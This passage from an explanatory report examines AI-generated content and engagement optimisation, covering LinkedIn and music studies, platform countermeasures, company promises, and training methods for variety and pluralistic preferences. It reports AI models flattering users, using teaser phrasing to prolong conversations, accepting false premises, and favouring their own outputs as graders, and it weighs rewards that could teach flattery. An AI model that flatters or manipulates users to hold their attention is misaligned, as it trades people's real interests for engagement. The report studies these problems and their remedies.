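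Dana Suskind, a professor of pediatrics at the University of Chicago, has warned that such videos could wire children's brains "in incorrect ways". This is an expert's concern about early learning, not a measured effect of AI videos. Carelessly made children's videos existed before AI, so a good study would compare children who watched AI-made lessons with children who watched human-made lessons that were just as cheap to produce.

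### AI writing on LinkedIn

Text posts provide better data on whether AI increases engagement, because researchers can compare many posts by the same person. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) collected 995,629 LinkedIn posts published between June 2025 and February 2026 for *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*. A detection program scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited it. The main comparison covered 106,968 authors with at least two posts each.

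Posts with an AI score 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts received 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments), which is about one extra reaction or comment on a typical post. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of this association. Length explained 59.9%, and the absence of links 34.0%. After the researchers controlled for all ten features, the AI score had no detectable association with total engagement, but it still had a small one with comments.

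Posts with higher AI scores also asked for engagement more often, for example by telling readers to comment "TRUST" to receive a secret to making money. The differences were small for any one author. A post that scored 0.1 higher was 3.1% more likely to ask for comments, which raises the share of posts that do so from 3.1% to only about 3.2%. All requests for engagement together explained just 4.8% of the extra engagement. The longer posts did well, but this doesn't show that they pandered to readers.

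The fifth of authors with the highest AI scores asked for comments in 3.4% of their posts, compared with 1.0% for the fifth with the lowest scores, and wrote about politics in 1.6%, compared with 5.9%. AI may have made their writing safer and more promotional, or people who already wrote that way may have been quicker to adopt AI.

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 received 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting history than in the first. Those whose scores fell by at least that much received 6.4% less, and those whose scores barely changed received 1.9% more.

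None of this proves that AI caused the extra engagement. An author might use AI mainly for important posts, such as those announcing a new job, which would do well anyway. Someone who decides to build an audience might start using AI, writing longer posts and choosing more popular subjects at the same time. Comparing each author's posts only with their own other posts removes fixed differences between people, such as fame, but not these changes in what one person is trying to do.

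Another difficulty is that the detector's score must partly measure a polished style that people can produce themselves. It gave LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the recent posts, and put 6.6% of the older ones in its highest category for AI writing. Repeating the comparison on the older posts would be a useful check, because AI can't explain any link between score and engagement there. A randomised experiment in which authors write posts with and without AI could settle whether using AI affects engagement. When Nextdoor ran such a test on email subject lines, ChatGPT's versions reduced visits.

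Even if AI helps individual authors, the benefit may not last once everyone uses it. Readers have limited time, so if every post became longer and more polished, none would stand out. Each author would still have a reason to use AI, because anyone who gave it up alone would fall behind.

### Music that few people play

Supply and demand are easier to separate in music, because a streaming service can count both uploads and plays. In September 2025 Deezer, a French service, reported that it was receiving more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 28% of all new uploads. By November it was receiving more than 50,000 a day, or 34%. But AI tracks accounted for about 0.5% of plays in September, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those plays to be fraudulent. If 70% were fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks made up about 0.15% of all plays.

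In streaming fraud, someone uploads tracks and has software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. These tracks don't need to pander to anyone, because only bots listen to them. The uploader does need many tracks, because the fraud is harder to notice when the plays are spread across thousands of them. Paying by the play can therefore lead to a lot of generic music that is no evidence of public taste.

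The gap between uploads and listening partly reflects how Deezer measured them. The 28% covers only new tracks, many of which hardly anyone will play, whether or not they were made with AI, while most listening goes to songs already in the catalogue. AI's share of plays among new tracks would be a fairer comparison. Deezer also leaves the AI tracks it detects out of its automatic recommendations, which explains part of the low listening. The figures do show that AI music can make up a large share of uploads without making up a large share of listening, at least when the service doesn't promote it.

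### Labels and other countermeasures

Labels could help if people avoid content once they know AI made it. Wu and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments on this. AI labels on TikTok posts reduced engagement. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by people. They also liked the same artworks less with an AI label than when they believed people had made them. This agrees with the poetry experiment in which readers rated poems lower when they thought AI had written them.

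These results may explain how people can dislike AI content in surveys and still reward it on LinkedIn, where authors usually don't disclose it. But a label penalises a careful AI animation as much as a careless one. Makers who expect a label to lose them viewers have a reason to hide their use of AI, and detectors will miss some of their videos. If viewers then assume that unlabelled videos are human-made, the hidden AI videos could benefit.

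Platforms have mostly given users more control instead of banning AI content. In 2025 TikTok announced a setting that lets people see more or less of it, along with a $2 million fund for education about AI. LinkedIn introduced a way for users to report slop. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that its existing rules against paying for mass-produced, repetitive videos covered what it now called "inauthentic" content. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Wired that how much AI a video uses doesn't make it better or worse. A rule against repetition fits this view and targets the copying of successful videos more directly than a rule against AI would, but to enforce it YouTube has to decide when a series has become too formulaic.

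There is little public evidence on how well any of these measures work. Kapwing tested TikTok's default feed after TikTok had announced its new setting, and slop still made up 59% of the videos. This doesn't show that the setting fails, because it was meant for people who choose to change it. TikTok could measure the setting's effect by changing it for a random group of users and tracking what they watched and whether they were glad they had watched it.

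Platforms have conflicting incentives. Kapwing notes that brainrot keeps people watching, but advertisers may not want to appear beside it. According to a BBC journalist, comments criticising an AI video often get far more likes than the video itself. Those comments may still help the video if the ranking counts every response as engagement. The same problem arose at Facebook, where BuzzFeed's posts earned points from the arguments under them.

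### Could a platform automate the whole loop?

The feed Altman warned about would go further than makers who copy each other. Software would generate videos, show them to people, record how long they watched, and adjust the generator to produce more of what kept them watching. Much of this already exists in separate systems. For example, Meta trained its advert-writing model on records of past clicks, although advertisers still chose which versions to run.

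ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou are well placed to build such a system because each owns both a video generator and a large video platform. Sacra points out that this gives them both videos and engagement data for training. But a company could use that data only to select well-made clips for ordinary training, and Sacra doesn't show that any of the three rewards its generator for holding viewers' attention. OpenAI's account of the Sora feed describes using people's responses to choose which videos to show, not to train the model that made them. A fully automatic loop is therefore still a forecast, although companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to rule out that one already exists.

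Video would be harder to optimise in this way than an advert's text. Meta's reward model had millions of past tests to learn from, yet it was only slightly better than chance at picking the more popular advert. A video involves many more choices, and a platform can't tell from viewing time which of them kept someone watching. Generating enough versions to find out would also be expensive, as Sora's bills suggest.

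Automation would matter most if it let platforms make videos for individual viewers. Someone who copies successful videos by hand needs a formula that appeals to millions of people, such as a kitten defeating a bear. An automatic system could learn what one person keeps watching and make new videos like it each night.

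## Attempts to reward something other than engagement

A company that doesn't want its models to learn what keeps each person watching can forbid it, train them for variety, collect better data about people's tastes, or reward a different goal. Developers and researchers have tried all four, but mostly through written promises or small experiments.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Three months after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it did not judge ChatGPT's success by clicks or time spent. According to *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and less time in the app is often a sign that ChatGPT helped them do it. OpenAI also began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

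The company does track whether people come back each day, week or month, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. This measures retention, which is still a form of engagement. It is probably a better measure than session length, because a good quick answer can bring someone back. But some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues wanted a chatbot more over time while liking it less, and they would be classed as satisfied if the company looked only at return visits.

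The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells models not to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2025). Users and outside developers cannot switch this rule off. In one example, a free-plan user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and a model that follows the rule replies that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the same section commits the company to optimising replies for users' benefit "and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site".

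Somebody has to decide which minutes are "non-beneficial" to the user. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the same increase in visit length could leave a user much better or worse off.

Other parts of the Spec deal with particular kinds of pandering. Since October 2025 it has discouraged language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on a model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Models in the Pander Score study often accepted such premises when given a task.

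As *SpecEval* (2025) describes, Anthropic trains its Claude models against a constitution, a document of principles for their behaviour. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person because they make our lives better, not out of compulsion. A count of visits can't show whether Claude meets this standard, because it doesn't record why people come back.

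Promises about a company's aims also don't prevent accidents. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended GPT-4o to flatter people. In March 2026, six months after adding its rule about other objectives, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". A similar teaser was the most effective tactic in the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. OpenAI didn't say what caused the phrasing, but it can arise from ordinary preference training.

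### Checking whether models follow the rules

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the Spec. OpenAI's own GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

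The model that did best was therefore also the grader. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) cites research in which language models favoured answers from their own family. OpenAI's researchers checked the scoring guide for each conversation by hand, which should limit this bias. But the test has fewer than three conversations for each point, so it measures each point only roughly, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The conversations are also short and ordinary, so they wouldn't reveal a habit that grows over weeks of use, or one that appears only with the 2% of users who reward it, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

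People outside a company can run tests like this too, and *SpecEval* compares models' behaviour with their developers' published rules. But tests of replies can't show what a company rewarded. A model could pass every test and still have been chosen for launch because more people came back to it in an A/B test. To check a promise about time spent, an auditor would need to see the reward signals, their weights, and the measures the company uses to decide which version to launch.

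### What advertising does to the incentive

OpenAI now sells advertising as well as subscriptions. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* cover campaigns that businesses run through a service called Ads Manager.

Advertising gives a company more reason to increase use than subscriptions do. Suppose each reply costs 1 cent to produce. If a subscriber paying $20 a month goes from 500 replies to 1,000, the company's income after costs falls from $15 to $10. If a free user sees adverts worth 2 cents per reply, the same increase raises it from $5 to $10. Subscriptions still give the company a reason to keep people from cancelling, but not to lengthen every conversation.

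Advertising could also affect what a chatbot recommends. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, a commentary from NYU's Stern School of Business, questions whether users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue to put accuracy before profit. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to pursue revenue, but a company could get a similar result without giving any model that goal, by A/B testing several versions and keeping whichever earned most. This argument is about incentives and isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

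The pressure to optimise for engagement may grow. Kommers and Holtzman expect entertainment to become a main source of income for AI companies, which have enormous investments to recover and may not earn enough from work tools.

### Rewarding answers for being different

Several newer methods try to make answers less formulaic by comparing each one with the model's other answers to the same request, instead of scoring it alone. Rules about honesty and revenue don't solve this problem, because a model can follow them and still write about a lighthouse for everyone who asks for a story.

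Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), one of the methods in Song's survey, changes which examples a model learns from. Suppose a model writes ten stories and a reward model rates six of them as good, five about lighthouses and one about a launderette. Ordinary preference training would often use the highest-scoring story as the example to follow, and that story is probably about a lighthouse. DivPO favours the launderette story because it is both good and rare, though it may be slightly worse than the best lighthouse story.

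Another method, CRPO, rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Surprise isn't enough by itself. Larson found that an early humour reward passed shuffled nonsense about as often as witty replies.

A more exact approach sets a target for how often each kind of answer should appear. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, explain why the obvious way of doing this fails. Their training algorithm generates a group of answers to one request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same mark for the group's overall variety, none is above average and the model learns nothing. They therefore give each answer its own reward:

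A = 2 × (q − p)

Here q is the target share for that kind of answer, and p is its share among the other answers in the group.

Suppose the target is for a quarter of stories to take place in each of four settings, and in a group of nine stories, seven are set at a lighthouse, one on a ship and one in a school. For each lighthouse story, six of the other eight share its setting, so the reward is 2 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −1. The ship and school stories share their settings with none of the other eight, so each gets 2 × (0.25 − 0) = 0.5. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward, −0.67, which leaves each lighthouse story with −0.33 and each of the other two with 1.17. Training therefore makes lighthouses less likely and ships and schools more likely. The algorithm can't directly reward the fourth setting, a farm, until the model writes a story set on one.

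Arabi and colleagues tested their method on tasks with a fixed list of outcomes, such as coin tosses and survey answers, not on stories. They asked a small model to imitate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Training cut its probability of answering "heads" from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. On kinds of distribution the model hadn't trained on, its typical error was still 0.38, where 0 is as good as a perfect sampler and 1 is about as bad as possible. Training took one to three hours on a single chip and largely preserved the model's other abilities, whereas training it directly on the target probabilities harmed them.

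To use this method for fiction, someone would have to decide what share of stories should feature a lighthouse, for example, and software would have to recognise each kind of story. A model could also meet a target mix of settings by writing the same plot in all of them, which would make the mix a poor measure of variety.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, the method proposed in the paper on typicality bias, needs no further training. A person or an app asks the model for several stories instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability. Even if the model still favours typical answers, a typical answer to this request should contain a range of stories rather than just the most typical one.

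For example, a model might offer five stories, assigning a probability of 40% to one about a lighthouse and 15% to each of the others. An app that picks among them at those rates will show the lighthouse story 40% of the time, even if the model would almost always write about a lighthouse when asked for a single story.

There is some reason to expect this to work, because language models are often better at describing a distribution than at drawing from it. The small model that Arabi and colleagues used correctly described at least 90% of the targets in each of five common families, but its answers were far from matching them. However, the request had specified those targets, whereas when a model says that a story has a 15% probability, the figure may not correspond to anything.

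Changing the request also has limits. The best method Arabi and colleagues tried without training removed only 19% of their model's error. With stories, an app has to pay to generate five in order to show one. Asking for a list discourages a model from repeating itself within one conversation, but a million users could still receive much the same list.

### Copying the range of human answers

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests whether more training on people's answers can restore variety. It measures variety by how often two answers to the same request match. If a model gives four answers equally often, two answers match 25% of the time. If it gives one of the four 70% of the time and the others 10% each, two answers match 52% of the time, so the model effectively offers about half as many choices.

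Training can make a language model's output less narrow. On opinion surveys, repeated answers from three of the four small models in the study typically matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as different people's answers did. After training on enough of people's answers, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, where some models started out too varied, training also moved them towards the human level of variety.

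This method needs many human answers to the same request. Surveys provide them, but there is no comparable collection of stories. A model that matched the variety of human stories would also reproduce some of the weaker ones. Developers who then used preference training to improve quality might narrow the output again.

### Showing raters answers that really differ

Preference data can record only the tastes that people can express by choosing among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every answer on offer is secular, people's choices can't show that some of them wanted a religious one.

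The researchers, most of them at Meta, asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers selected to express different values. People's choices varied widely within each country. The team also collected ordinary answers to the same requests from 21 models. The models' English answers nearly all favoured secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The comparison isn't quite even, because people chose from a deliberately varied set while each model gave its usual answer. It also relies on GPT-4o's classification of the models' answers, which was 80% to 91% accurate.

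Developers often show raters up to four answers drawn separately from a model. On average, only 15% of such sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security first. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the shares to 60% and 53%. With these sets, four standard training methods became better at steering models towards each kind of value. Prompting one model this way also worked better than drawing separate answers from 21 models.

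The team used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. People also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

To serve minority tastes, a developer must keep track of who voted for what, as well as offer better candidates. In the earlier example with three groups of story readers, the readers could choose among all four styles, but pooling their votes still put everyone's second choice first. Community Alignment helps because many of its annotators rated several conversations, so researchers can study one person's or one group's preferences separately.

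A separate reward model for each person could give more drama to a user who loves it. It could also learn that another user likes to hear that every quarrel is someone else's fault, and the more accurately it predicted his votes, the more it would reward flattery. There are already signs of this danger. Giving models a profile of the user made them agree more often when they shouldn't, and ranking Twitter posts by users' stated preferences hid posts from their political opponents.

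OpenAI's rules allow a user to change a model's tone just by the way they write, but say that only an explicit instruction should change the model's defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. Personal reward models could be limited in the same way, adapting to each user's taste in style while applying the same standard of accuracy to everyone. This would work for the user who loves drama, but less well for advice about a quarrel, where facts and preferences are harder to separate.

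### Adding a second goal to the reward

A developer who wants engagement without a particular side effect can subtract the side effect from the reward. For news, the formula might be:

R = engagement − λ × polarisation

Here λ (lambda) sets how much polarisation counts. The table uses invented scores for three versions of an article.

| Version | Engagement | Polarisation | R if λ = 0 | R if λ = 0.5 | R if λ = 2 |
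|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative | 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 | −6 |
| Balanced | 9 | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Dry | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |

With no penalty for polarisation, the provocative version scores highest. With a moderate penalty, the balanced version scores highest, because it has a tenth less engagement than the provocative one but less than half the polarisation. With a heavy penalty, the dry version scores highest, though it loses much more engagement for a smaller further reduction in polarisation.

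*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a language model trained to rewrite news articles for both high engagement and low polarisation. Training increased engagement without significantly increasing polarisation. The model did this by adjusting features, such as provocative language, that strongly affected polarisation but had less effect on engagement. As the researchers gave more weight to reducing polarisation, the articles became less polarising but also less engaging.

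The first improvements may reduce engagement only slightly, but a company that wants to go further has to accept a larger loss. Zuckerberg faced this choice over reshares at Facebook and was unwilling to give up much engagement. The formula also covers only harms that someone has thought of and can measure, so an article could become less accurate without any change in R.

### Asking people later

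Ratings collected later might reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. Kommers and Holtzman draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the experiencing self and the remembering self. Views and likes record how people respond at the time, while asking them a week later whether a story stayed with them or whether some advice worked would record how they judge it after the fact.

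The timing of user ratings can change which chatbot style looks better. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots lost more than half of their early lead in engagement ratings over a month. A company that trained on the later ratings would have had less reason to choose the relationship-seeking style.

Such ratings are slow to collect, and it is hard to tell which of 200 replies contributed to a good month. Predicting the ratings isn't yet a good substitute, since the predictions one platform described to Cunningham and colleagues explained only about 4% of the variation in real survey answers.

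Later ratings may work better for comparing whole versions of a model. By a standard calculation, a company would need answers from about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A service with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many, although people who have stopped using it are less likely to answer. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but did not describe the method. Altman's six-month test for Sora was also retrospective, but OpenAI announced the app's closure before the six months were up.

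### "Thick entertainment"

Kommers and Holtzman propose a more ambitious goal called "thick entertainment". The name comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who argued that explaining what a symbol or ritual means requires describing its social setting. They argue that stories help people make sense of their experiences, form an identity and connect with others, and that AI-made culture should contribute to this. Views, shares and comments are "thin" measures because they don't measure any of this.

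Kommers and Holtzman suggest paying attention to friction, meaning that a work resists or challenges its audience, and to ambiguity, which leaves room for interpretation. AI developers usually try to remove both. Kommers and Holtzman think popular and even AI-made work can be thick, and they aren't asking for everything to be high art. They point to *Adolescence*, a 2025 television series about a 13-year-old accused of murder, which dealt with painful questions and was still one of Netflix's most viewed shows that year. The series shows that demanding work can attract a large audience, though one hit doesn't prove that it usually does.

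Kommers and Holtzman deliberately avoid a fixed definition and warn against optimising for something just because we know how to measure it. A reward built from their suggestions could fail in the same ways as the others. Rewarding friction might produce a chatbot that argues for the sake of it, and rewarding ambiguity might produce vague stories. If developers rewarded stories that readers called meaningful, a model might learn to write about fathers clutching their dead daughters' toys, as GPT-4o did in the kitsch experiment.

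A measure of meaning would be safer if nobody trained on it. A company could train a model on other signals, ask a sample of readers weeks later what they remembered and why it mattered to them, and use the answers only to look for problems. Launching whichever version scores best would still optimise for the measure to some extent, but far less than thousands of training steps would, and the company can change its questions between launches. It also has to act on the answers. OpenAI failed to act on expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.
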